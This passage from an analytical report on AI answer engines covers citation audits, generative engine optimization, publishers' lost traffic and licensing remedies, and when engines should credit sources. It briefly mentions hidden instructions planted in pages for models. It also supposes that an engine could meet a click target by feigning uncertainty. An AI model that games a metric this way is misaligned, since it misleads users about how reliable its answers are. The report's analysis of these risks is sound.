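An auditor should spread questions over many days and include the differences between days in the margin of error, because asking more questions on one day doesn't show how much citations vary from day to day. On the first day of Sielinski's study, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with an interval of 2.4–4.2%. It received almost none on the next eight days. Mehri and colleagues simulated audits in which results varied from day to day but the intervals ignored that variation. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 76% of the time with 25 questions and only 16% of the time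 with 1,600, because the extra questions narrowed the intervals around a figure distorted by the particular days sampled.

### The margin of error on a support rate

Suppose an auditor grades 1,000 statements and finds that citations support 85% of them. If the statements are independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) = 0.022, or about 2.2 points

But the statements come from 100 answers with 10 statements each. If the engine's search found poor pages for one answer, several of its statements will probably fail together. The auditor therefore learns less about the engine from ten statements in one answer than from one statement in each of ten answers.

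The design effect measures this loss. It is the number of grouped statements that carry as much information as one independent statement. If the correlation within answers is 0.2, then:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 1,000 statements give only as much precision as about 357 independent ones, so the margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.8, from 2.2 percentage points to about 3.7.

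The auditor can recover some precision without grading more statements by taking five from each of 200 answers, which would give a margin of about 3.0 points. If the original 100 answers are split equally among four languages, the margin for each language is about 7.4 points. The margin on the difference between two engines, each with its own 100 answers, is about 5.2 points, so scores of 85% and 81% wouldn't establish which engine is better.

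Repeated runs of the same question add another layer of grouping. Twenty questions asked five times each produce 100 answers, but they give less information than answers to 100 different questions. The auditor should treat all the answers to a question as one group when calculating the margin of error.

### Correcting the judge model

These margins cover sampling error but not mistakes by the judge model. To correct for those, people should grade a random sample of the statements the judge passed and another of those it failed. Suppose the judge passes 850 of the 1,000 statements, and people agree with 95% of the passes they check but find that 20% of the failed statements they check should have passed. The corrected support rate is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 84%. If people checked only 100 of each, uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone adds a margin of nearly 4 points.

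Xu and colleagues had people check 20 verdicts from each of the judge's five categories, and 98 of the 100 were correct. In both errors, the judge had overstated the support for a claim. There was one in each of the two categories that count as support, which together contained 89% of all claims. Weighted by how common each category was, accuracy was 95.6%. But one error in 20 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%, so more of the human checks should have gone to those two categories. The model that split the overviews into claims had also missed 17% of the facts in a checked sample, and facts missed at that step never reached the judge.

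The auditor should report support, credit to originals, visibility and the other properties separately, each with its own margin of error. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources in an overview had little to do with whether they supported its claims, so a combined score could hide a serious weakness in either. The auditor should also state the rule for counting citations. In data from Mehri and colleagues, 72% of possible website-question pairs counted as cited if the website appeared in any of 11 to 13 rounds, compared with an average of 19% in a single round.

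### What spoils an audit

Published audit questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune the engine to them. A model may also answer more carefully if a question looks like a test. The auditor can keep some questions private, replace them regularly and write them as ordinary users would. If an engine does much better on the published questions than on equally difficult private ones, the published score is suspect.

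Companies also update their products without notice. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran their audit, the ChatGPT website didn't show logged-out users which model had answered. Wang and colleagues submitted each question by both routes within seconds, so an update was unlikely to happen between the two submissions. But they could not rule out hidden experiments in which the company gives different users different versions. Repeating a small fixed set of questions throughout the audit would help reveal a sudden change.

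Using a browser with no history makes the audit easier to repeat, but most users have a history, which may personalize their answers. An auditor could ask volunteers to run some of the questions from their own accounts, then report those results separately.

Blocked pages can distort the support rate. Xu and colleagues excluded social media pages because they couldn't collect them reliably, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram accounted for about 13% of citations. For 7.0% of claims, the judge found nothing relevant in the text it had, and some of those claims may have been based on excluded videos.

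Answers without citations cause a similar problem. ChatGPT gave no citations in 58% of the repeated runs by Schulte and colleagues. They left those runs out of their overlap figures, which makes sense for measuring overlap, but an audit of crediting has to report them. Chen and colleagues got no links from Claude for most informational and shopping queries until they told it to search. Adding that instruction gives an audit more citations to grade, but the audit then no longer tests what users get by default.

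### Pages written to attract citations

Generative engine optimization means changing web pages so that answer engines cite them more often. Tian and colleagues built a tool that runs a page through a simulated engine, compares it with a competing page that the engine cited, edits the original page and repeats the process. The tool raised citation rates by a relative 15–40% while changing only about 5% of the content. A 40% relative increase would raise a page's citation rate from 20% of answers to 28%.

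Some of these edits help readers, such as repairing a page whose text won't load. But a herbicide maker could publish a page that calls its own product the safest for lawns. If an engine repeats the claim and cites the page, the citation passes the support test. An auditor should therefore record who publishes each cited page and whether they profit from the claim. Saving the page's code as well as its visible text can reveal hidden instructions to the model.

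Keeping the audit's questions secret gives only partial protection, because Tian and colleagues measured an improvement even on questions the tool had not used while editing. Claims of success on live engines also need checking. Sielinski notes that a rise from 8% to 11% of ChatGPT search's citations is within the usual range of sampling noise.

### Checks that need the company's logs

Some engines return a list labeled "search results", but auditors cannot use the lists from Perplexity or ChatGPT to tell which pages the engine read and left uncredited. Mehri and colleagues planned a study that relied on Perplexity's list, then withdrew the design because the list was identical to the citations in every response they had. In their ChatGPT data, only 5 of 604 credited pages appeared among the 1,481 listed search results.

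| Question | What an outsider can check | What the company's logs add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page support the statement? | The page as it stood when the answer appeared | The text the engine received |
| Did the original get the credit? | Which page published first | Whether the search returned the original |
| Did the pages it used get credit? | Visits recorded by cooperating websites | Every search it ran and page it retrieved |
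| Did the product change during the audit? | Shifts in repeated questions | Model versions and experiment groups |
| Do the questions reflect real use? | Public collections of chats | How often people ask each kind of question |
| Do users follow the links? | The browsing of recruited volunteers | Clicks by all users |

To find out which pages the model relied on, the auditor would also need the company's permission to rerun answers with altered pages. The European Union has begun to make more access possible. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT under rules that provide for independent audits and access to data for researchers.

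Publishers' server logs are a partial substitute. They can show that an engine fetched a page just before it answered, even if it didn't credit the page. But an engine that answers from a stored copy leaves no such record.

Server logs can also help an auditor check the company's records. The auditor can ask the company for its log entries on the audit's own questions and compare them with the saved answers. If a cooperating website recorded a visit that the company's log omits, the log is incomplete.

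## What lost visits do to those who produce information

Many publishers depend on visits for income. They argue that when an engine answers from their pages and the reader doesn't click through, they lose the money that pays for those pages, so people write fewer of them and later answers get worse. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps of this argument than for the last ones.

### Why information is hard to pay for

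In a 1962 essay on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that information can cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Society benefits most from information when it is free to everyone, but then nobody earns back the cost of producing it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying.

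Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a related problem in financial markets in 1980. Suppose some traders pay for research on a company and trade on what they learn. Their trades move the share price, which everyone can see. If the price reflected everything they had learned, other traders would do just as well by looking at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, and there would be none for the price to reflect. The price must therefore leave out enough of what these traders learn for them to earn a return on their research. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that he and a graduate student, Màxim Ventura-Bolet, had extended this argument to AI companies that take content without paying for it.

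On the web, publishers earned a return on the information they produced when readers visited their pages. A traditional search engine showed a title and a line or two, and the reader had to open the page for the rest. Agarwal and Sen list what a publisher could gain from a visit: advertising income, subscriptions, data about its readers, brand recognition and lasting relationships. Wikipedia gets donations and new editors from its visitors. An answer that contains everything the reader wanted removes the reason to visit, and with it the publisher's return, just as a perfectly informative share price removes the return from gathering information.

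### The accounts of one article

Suppose an article comparing herbicides costs $1,200 to research and write. With 50,000 visits worth 3 cents each, it would bring in $1,500, for a profit of $300. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced visits by 40% on the searches where they appeared. The same reduction here would leave 30,000 visits and $900 in revenue, so a publisher who expected that $300 loss wouldn't commission the article.

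A licence fee of $300, or 1.5 cents for each of the 20,000 lost visits, would let the article break even. A fee of $600, or 3 cents per lost visit, would restore its original revenue.

The result depends on where the visits come from and how much each is worth. The example assumes that every visitor arrives from a search with an overview. If only half do, the loss is 20%, and the article earns $1,200 and just covers its cost. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a thousand page views bring an advertising-funded site about $9 to $31. They multiply an average of 5.22 advertising slots per page by typical prices, the share of slots that sell and the publisher's cut. The example's 3 cents a visit is near the top of that range. At 1 cent, the article would have earned only $500 before losing any visits, and no publisher would have written it for the advertising.

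A 40% loss of visits can also reduce the number of articles by more or less than 40%. An article that costs $1,200 and would have earned more than $2,000 is still profitable after the loss, and one that would have earned less than $1,200 was never profitable. Only the articles in between disappear, so the effect on production depends on how many of a publisher's articles fall in that range.

### From one article to the whole supply

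Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem*, model news producers who earn money from visits and can publish true or false stories. AI makes information easier to process and pass on, but it threatens the producers' income. They find that without adequate regulation, including protection of intellectual property, the amount of truthful information may fall and the share of misinformation may rise. In a discussion of the paper, Wei Li (2025) describes a trade-off between gains in gathering and transmitting information and losses in producing it, and theory alone can't settle which is larger.

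Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, asks which publishers would leave first. In this model, the engine keeps a share *e* of a page's value without sending a visit back. A publisher of quality *θ*, from 0 to 1, can stay open to the engine's crawler or block it:

revenue if open = r × (1 − e) × θ

revenue if closed = ω × θ − κ

Suppose search visits earn a publisher *r* = 10 per unit of quality, subscriptions and licences earn *ω* = 6 per unit, and leaving has a fixed cost of *κ* = 2. If the engine keeps 40% of the value, a publisher of quality θ earns 6θ by staying open and 6θ − 2 by closing, so everyone stays. Leaving becomes profitable for some publishers once the engine keeps more than 60%. The best publishers leave first, because they earn the most from subscriptions and the fixed cost is the same for everyone. At 80%, every publisher with a quality above 0.5 has left, and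 the engine can draw its answers only from those that remain.

The publishers who stay earn less and so add less new content. Peyronnet also assumes that they shift toward material that dates quickly, because engines are best at extracting content that lasts. Above a certain threshold of *e*, new content no longer replaces what goes out of date, and the part of the web that crawlers can read shrinks toward nothing. A single engine that plans for the long run would stay below that threshold. Competition weakens this restraint, because an engine that holds back bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with its rivals. As the number of engines grows, the share they keep rises toward the threshold.

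In this model, too much extraction eventually hurts users too, even if they always prefer a direct answer to a visit. They benefit from more extraction when the set of pages is fixed, but more extraction leads to fewer and worse pages, so the extraction rate that is best for them in the long run is also below the threshold.

The model describes a mechanism, but Peyronnet has not fitted it to data that could show how near the threshold is. Part of the collapse is also built into the model, because open publishers' income from search visits pays for all new content. If engines keep everything, new content stops by definition. The model leaves out content funded by grants or salaries or produced by volunteers. Publishers who block the crawler may also go on writing for their subscribers, so some readers would still have content that the engines lose. Peyronnet mentions a rival model in which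 AI takes over the easy tasks and the overall quality of people's contributions can rise.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer one another's questions, is the clearest case of lost visits leading to less new information, because its visitors write its content. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two studies from 2024 that found lower participation and fewer new questions after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

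Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. This is an estimate of ChatGPT's causal effect, provided that nothing else reduced activity on Stack Overflow alone during those months. Experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and the remaining posts got no better ratings, which suggests that ChatGPT displaced useful posts as well as repetitive beginners' questions.

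People stopped asking questions in public because they could get answers from ChatGPT in private, where nobody else can read or correct them. Better citations would not have prevented this, and ChatGPT had no web search at the time.

By contrast, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe research that found more comments, from more people, in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. For many searches, Reddit seldom ranked at the top of ordinary results, but the overviews cite it often, and it has a data-sharing agreement with Google. A site in that position can gain visitors, whereas Wikipedia had more visitors to lose because it already ranked near the top.

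### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied how the American launch of AI Overviews in May 2024 affected visits to Wikipedia. They compared English articles with their German and French versions, because AI Overviews did not reach ordinary search in Germany or France until 2025 at the earliest. Over the rest of 2024, monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

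A 5% loss in English Wikipedia's traffic is compatible with the experiment's 40% loss in clicks. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google shows an overview on an estimated 18% of searches in outside audits and 41% in the experiment. If each overview removes 40% of clicks, multiplying the three figures gives a loss of 3% to 7%.

The estimate holds if the editions would have drifted apart after the launch anyway, provided the drift was no more than 40% (for German) or 35% (for French) of the largest shift before the launch. It may not hold if the drift was larger. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of referrals.

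Wikipedia sells no advertising, but losing visits could reduce its number of donors and editors. The best evidence that a smaller audience discourages writers comes from the Chinese government's block on Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, studied by Zhang and Zhu (2011) and cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. People outside mainland China could still edit, but they had lost most of their readers, and their contributions fell by about 43%. The block also removed many of their fellow editors, so we can't estimate the effect of a 5% loss of visits by simply scaling down this result.

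Researchers have not found a comparable effect from AI. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles. These articles, especially new ones, may also have received fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive. Lyu and colleagues note that editors may react more slowly than readers.

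*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) tracks English Wikipedia from 2001 to 2025. Monthly article edits peaked around 2007 and have since fallen by about 55%, while the number of people editing articles has fallen by 69%. The decline began about 15 years before ChatGPT, so a chart of falling edits is poor evidence that AI reduces editing. When ChatGPT appeared, edits to the pages where editors set and discuss policy dropped by 22% to 25% relative to article edits, but the long-term trends didn't change. Because the study used article editing as its baseline, it could not show whether ChatGPT had reduced article editing itself, which is the effect the free-riding argument depends on.

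### News publishers

Publishers have reported large falls in traffic from Google. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) covers one of the largest. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. It also reports that 19 members of the trade body Digital Content Next lost between 1% and 25% of their Google traffic in May and June 2025.

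These trends measure different things. The 89% is a worst-case rate, so it doesn't mean that DMG Media lost 89% of its visits. Google's share of the New York Times's traffic fell from 44% to 35.5% in three years, which could partly reflect growth in other traffic.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examined when 30 newspaper sites lost visits. Before May 2024, the sites lost some direct visits (from people who came straight to them), but visits from search held steady. Search visits began to fall only after Google launched AI Overviews that month. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, so the timing doesn't show how much each change contributed to the fall. Agarwal and Sen's experiment makes it likely that the overviews caused part of the fall, but not that they caused all of it.

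The effect on revenue depends on how much a publisher relies on Google. Digiday reports that People Inc., a magazine publisher, gets 24% of its traffic from Google search and blamed AI Overviews for a dip in automated advertising sales. In the experiment, people made about 19% fewer clicks across all searches when overviews were switched on. If traffic from Google fell by that much, a publisher with People Inc.'s share of Google traffic would lose less than 5% of its visits, while a site that got 80% of its visits from Google would lose about 15%.

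Publishers have not visibly cut production in response to lost visits. Zhao and Berman found that editorial and content work made up a growing share of publishers' job postings. The publishers did not put out more text, but their pages gained interactive features and advertising technology much faster than retailers' pages did. This is limited evidence that production held up, because the editorial share of postings can rise while total hiring falls, and the study's main analysis stops at May 2024, just as AI Overviews launched.

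The News Media Association, which represents UK publishers, told the competition authority that lost referrals weaken publishers' ability to invest in journalism. DMG Media's response to the authority's *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services* similarly warned that money will move to cheaper content if nobody pays for quality. Both organisations have a stake in the outcome, and their claims are forecasts rather than measurements. But a newsroom might well take years to shrink after its income falls, so the absence of cuts by 2024 is only weak evidence against them.

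### Information that needs no visits

Some producers of information don't depend on visits to their sites. Grants and salaries pay for a university's trial of mowing heights, and the university will run the next one whether or not anyone opens the press release. Weather services, statistical offices and courts publish because it is their job. A herbicide maker is happy for an answer engine to repeat its advice, with or without a click, and many hobbyists write for pleasure.

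Lost visits do little harm to university research, although lost credit may harm it. A scientist whose career depends on recognition has more reason to want to be named in the answer than to want visits to the page. A gardening site that rewrites a university's press release depends on visits much more than the university does. If the site closes, readers lose a convenient version of the finding, but the finding is still available.

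The free-riding argument therefore applies mainly to information that is expensive to produce and has no other source of funding, such as local reporting and independent product tests. Losing this information would also change the mix of what remains. For example, if a magazine stops testing herbicides but the manufacturers keep publishing, engines will have to answer from the manufacturers' pages.

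### Ways to replace the money

The herbicide article that lost 40% of its visits earns $300 less than it cost to produce. The table shows what each remedy would have to supply to make up the difference.

| Remedy | What would close the $300 gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better links | 10,000 more visits | Few users click |
| Licence | A $300 fee | Small publishers rarely get offers |
| Payment per crawl | 30 cents for each of 1,000 fetches | An engine can fetch a page once and reuse it |
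| Revenue sharing | $300 from a common pool | Someone must measure each page's use |
| Opt-out | Enough bargaining power to win a fee | The engine can use another page |
| Public funding | A $300 grant | The funder chooses what to support |

If citation links bring 7% of the article's remaining 30,000 visits, the same share as in the experiment, they bring 2,100 visits. To add 10,000 more, they would have to attract nearly six times as many clicks without taking any from the ordinary results. Radsch concludes from the 7% that citations won't save publishers, and criticizes policymakers for continuing to treat attribution as the answer. A better page design might raise the figure, but a sixfold increase seems unlikely.

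In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch argues that lost referrals are too narrow a measure of what AI companies owe publishers. Publishers' work also helped train the models and keeps their answers accurate and up to date. A payment based only on lost visits would not cover those contributions.

That argument is about what publishers deserve, which is different from what it takes to keep them producing. In the example, $300 is enough to get the article written, even if it is worth $5,000 to the engine's operator. If it is worth only $100 to the operator, the operator won't willingly pay $300, and the article needs another source of money however much readers value it. Radsch is right that attribution alone won't repay publishers, but paying them for everything they contribute could give them far more than they need to stay in business,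 or too little.

Most of the known licensing deals are private contracts between a large AI company and a famous publisher. The Reuters Institute reports that OpenAI appeared to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest. Local newspapers are almost absent from the market, according to Radsch. An article in ProMarket (2025) argues that such deals entrench the biggest AI companies because newcomers can't get the same data. Google has a broader licensing pilot with about 400 publishers, and Abu-Fadel cites reports that the company is testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

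A licensing deal doesn't protect a publisher's visits. Radsch reports that, at first, publishers with licences had a much higher click-through rate from AI products than those without. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost vanished, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that licensing can't supply the text for training. One article adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of words, so negotiating over it isn't worth anyone's time, and even the largest publishers own too little text. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. Sag sees a more plausible case for licensing pages that a model retrieves and closely paraphrases when it answers. That use also replaces visits most directly, and the engine can record it.

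**Payment per crawl.** Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and opened a marketplace where AI companies can pay for each page they crawl. DMG Media points out that publishers can't use this kind of tool against Google while it uses a single crawler for both search and AI, because blocking that crawler would remove them from ordinary search. Publishers also earn the same amount whether a fetched page is used in one answer or a million.

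**Revenue sharing.** Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro (2026), in *Sovereign Context Protocol*, propose to log every time an AI system gets content from a creator and to divide a pool of money accordingly:

creator's payment = pool × creator's weight ÷ total weight of all creators

The weight is the sum of all accesses to a creator's work, each multiplied by the amount of data delivered and by a factor for the type of request. Creators could check their payments against the log. But if an engine fetches the university's two-kilobyte summary of the lawn trial and the gardening site's 20-kilobyte rewrite of it 100 times each, the rewrite earns ten times as much. Any such scheme needs a way to tell which source an answer used and which was the original. Accurate attribution could therefore help publishers get paid even if nobody clicks, by showing who should get a share of the money.

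**Opt-outs.** The right to withhold pages gives publishers bargaining power only if many of them use it. The News Media Association concedes that if few do, Google can build its answers from other sites. Withholding may also reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman found that newspapers that blocked AI crawlers, mostly in 2023, had about 7% fewer visits over the next six weeks than comparable sites that hadn't. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because in the main analysis the effect was clearly different from zero in only one of three sets of traffic data, and it was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The cause is also unclear, since chatbots sent publishers few visitors in 2023 and blocking a crawler doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

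Radsch would prefer a licence set by law, with royalties fixed by a regulator and a right for publishers to opt out and negotiate for themselves. This could bring royalties to local newspapers that are left out of private deals. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) offers music as a hopeful precedent, because streaming services began to pay for listening after file sharing had wiped out much of the income from CDs. But a single publisher has much less to sell than a record label. A streaming service has to play the recording the listener asked for, while an answer engine can take a fact from any page that contains it, and copyright generally protects only the wording.

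**Public funding.** Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't have to make a profit, should finance research. The money covers the cost of finding something out, and everyone, including answer engines, can use the result for free. Taxpayers already fund weather data, official statistics and many field trials this way. Public funding is harder to apply to journalism, because reporters would depend on money from the governments they investigate.

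## Deciding when an engine should send users to the source

Publishers have good reason to want more visits, but a user who already has an answer may have no reason to visit the source. A duty to send people to sources therefore has to be justified by users' interests as well as publishers'.

### What users gain from a link

A link lets users check a claim, see what the answer left out and find out who is speaking. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by members of the DeepTRACE team, gives examples of all three. The researchers watched 21 people who had or were working toward a doctorate use Google and one of three answer engines. Participants asked about their own fields and about public debates, such as whether zoos should exist. One recognized a statement as true but couldn't find it in the cited source. Another found that a page cited for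 one side of a debate covered both. A third saw that the answer to a scientific question relied on a LinkedIn post.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at judging which answers to rely on, although they still relied on some answers they shouldn't have.

### How often people check

On average, Venkit and colleagues' participants hovered over about 2 sources and clicked about 1 on the answer engines, while on Google they hovered over 12 and clicked 4. Part of this gap arose because people using Google generally had to open pages to get a full answer, and because the answer engines displayed only about 4 sources.

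Participants also clicked fewer sources when the question leaned toward their own opinion (0.48 on average) than when it leaned the other way (1.72). The engines' answers often matched the slant of the question, so people checked least when the answer agreed with what they already believed.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and encouraged them to explore the links. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system, while satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Ordinary users probably check less, since these students were experts and knew they were being observed. But the students may have checked little because a wrong answer about why leaves change color would have had no consequences for them.

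Click rates also don't capture the checking that people do elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help and could consult its links or other websites. They used other websites most. 82 people used them to check all six questions and 63 used them to check none, which suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the question.

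In *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in the United States and India for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). The most common way these users checked an answer was to ask a second chatbot, which is a weak test if both chatbots draw on the same pages.

The CNTI interviewees mostly checked an answer when it contradicted what they believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. For visa applications and legal rights, some went to official sites or law firms. Well over half remembered getting wrong information from a chatbot, but few could describe a case, and nobody had stopped using chatbots because of it.

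Northwestern University researchers interviewed 20 people who use AI for news, and all 20 preferred it to going directly to a publisher, according to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). They knew the answers were imperfect and accepted this for most purposes, but still turned to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories.

This is a sensible way to save time if people can tell which answers need checking, but their ways of deciding can be unreliable. Some of the Northwestern participants looked for a name such as CNN among the citations and trusted the answer because they trusted CNN, often without clicking. One CNTI interviewee felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". They all assumed that the cited page supported the answer, but in Seo and colleagues' 2026 test, about three in ten citations did not.

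### Trust that the citations haven't earned

Two experiments tested whether citations raise trust even when they are invalid. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults search answers on nine topics, including inflation, vaccines and gun control. They randomly assigned people to see answers with or without reference links. Some links were valid, while others were broken or invented. Links increased both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and invalid links had as large an effect as valid ones. The increase in trust was statistically clear on only three of the nine topics, so the effect may depend on the subject.

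In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were either search results for that answer or links taken at random from other participants' questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

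The two studies disagree about whether people notice bad citations. One possible reason is that a link taken from someone else's question looks out of place when a person hovers over it, whereas an invented link can look relevant. However, few people hovered, and participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%).

Many answers are correct, so higher trust isn't harmful in itself. A useful signal would raise trust in good answers and lower it in bad ones, but people who don't open the links respond mainly to whether links are present.

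### Google's objection to wider attribution

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed that users should have a clear way to reach any content that made a "significant contribution" to an AI answer in Google's search. Google objected that this would be unworkable. If someone asks for the population of London, its system may retrieve pages about London in England and London in Canada, then discard the Canadian ones. Google argued that the discarded pages had still "contributed" in a loose sense, so to be sure of complying it would have to show "dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources". It said this would make search worse, damage users' trust in the sources and possibly reduce clicks to publishers.

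The London example is a good argument against crediting every page an engine retrieves, but not against crediting the pages it uses. On any ordinary reading, a discarded page about Ontario makes no significant contribution to an answer about England. Google's stronger argument is that "significant" is hard to define. The CMA dropped the phrase for that reason, according to its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

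*Search Arena* (2025) analyzed which of two AI search answers people preferred. Answers with more citations tended to win, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). This counts against Google's prediction that users would dislike the extra links, but it also shows that irrelevant links can make a poor answer more appealing.

People who ask research questions seem to be more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers about scientific literature and found that supporting citations helped an answer, while irrelevant ones hurt it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred fewer but more varied citations. Those results give Google some support.

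Google offered no click data for its claim that more attribution could mean fewer clicks, and the available experiments suggest the opposite. Li and Aral's participants clicked more when answers had links than when they had none. Ding and colleagues' participants were more likely to check citations when they saw five than when they saw one, perhaps because there were more to hover over. Neither experiment tested dozens of links, which could well clutter an answer and put people off.

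An engine can avoid showing too few or too many links by putting one or two well-matched links beside each important claim and keeping the full list of sources behind a button. Presentation seems to matter, since *When Should I Trust This?* cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when it opened in a dropdown within the answer.

### Credit, access and encouragement

The dispute is easier to settle if "sending users to the source" is split into three duties:

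- **Credit** means telling the user whose work the answer rests on.
- **Access** means giving the user a working, visible route to that work.
- **Encouragement** means giving the user a reason to go there.

The case for crediting sources is the strongest because a name takes a second to read and helps even users who never click. It lets them tell a health agency's advice from a manufacturer's. But crediting a source that doesn't support the text is worse than giving no credit, because people transfer their trust in the named source to the answer.

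Linking to a source takes up a little screen space and mainly benefits the minority of users who check it. They include people facing serious decisions, as well as journalists and auditors, whose findings can lead to corrections that help everyone. The link has to be easy to see, but Chapekis and colleagues note that an AI Overview on a phone may display no sources until the user taps "Show more". The drawback of linking is that being able to check a source can reassure people who never do.

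Encouragement asks for the user's time, so the case for it depends on the question. Leaving aside the pleasure or context that a page may offer, a visit is worth making if:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the visit reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the visit

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a two-minute visit to the source would reveal the error half the time. If the error is a wrong mower height that causes 20 minutes of extra work, the visit saves an average of 0.5 minutes, so it isn't worth making. If the error is wrong advice about a medicine that leads to three days in hospital, the visit saves an average of 108 minutes. An engine that urged people to visit the source in both cases would waste their time on the mower question and teach them to ignore the prompt when they ask about medicine.

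Visits may inconvenience users less than this suggests, since people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were about as satisfied when the extension hid the overviews. The producers' need for income is another reason to encourage visits, but it doesn't make an unnecessary visit useful to the user.

### How a click target could reward worse answers

A regulator or developer might try to make engines encourage users to visit sources by setting a target for clicks. Suppose 1,000 people ask what height to set their mower. An engine that gives the height and a link gets 10 clicks. If its answer is only that the height depends on the grass and that a linked guide has the details, it might get 400. Its score would be 40 times as high, but 400 people would have needed an extra step and the other 600 would have left without an answer.

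People click through to sources when an answer lacks detail. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets why they clicked through from chatbots to news sources (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). The most common reason, given by 51%, was that they wanted more detail. All 21 participants in Venkit and colleagues' study complained that the engines' answers lacked detail, and they often turned to Google instead because of it.

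People also click on sources because they doubt the answer. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to click because they wanted to verify the news. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. An engine could therefore meet a click target by sounding unsure of things it had good evidence for. An engine that became more reliable might also lose clicks because people had less reason to doubt it.

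A better test would first require a complete answer, then check whether users who needed more could find the right page. Clicks would still help compare two designs that give the same answer, but they shouldn't be a target by themselves.

### Four requests

A user asks how many grams are in six ounces. The engine multiplies 6 by 28.35 and answers 170. It doesn't need to credit anyone, because the conversion factor is a fixed standard and the engine did the arithmetic itself. If it shows the factor, the user can repeat the calculation without access to a source, so the engine has no reason to encourage a visit. Converting a cup of flour to grams is slightly different, because the weight depends on how tightly the flour is packed. If the engine takes its figure from a particular baking site, it should name and link to the site.

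**A breaking news story.** A user asks how many people are hurt after a factory explosion. The engine should credit the outlet or official who gave the figure and say when they gave it, because two sources may report different numbers an hour apart. To give the user access, it must link to a current report. One CNTI interviewee following a fast-moving story got links to month-old articles. Encouraging the user to visit the source is justified here because even a perfect answer will soon be out of date. The engine can give the latest figure and point to live coverage. The Reuters Institute reports that Google goes further for some searches, turning off AI Overviews for breaking or developing news and showing a row of news articles instead.

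When a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe, the answer itself must warn that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, because many users won't open a link. The engine should credit the health agency or official drug label behind the warning, not a forum post that agrees. It should link to the relevant passage, since few people will search a long label for one sentence.

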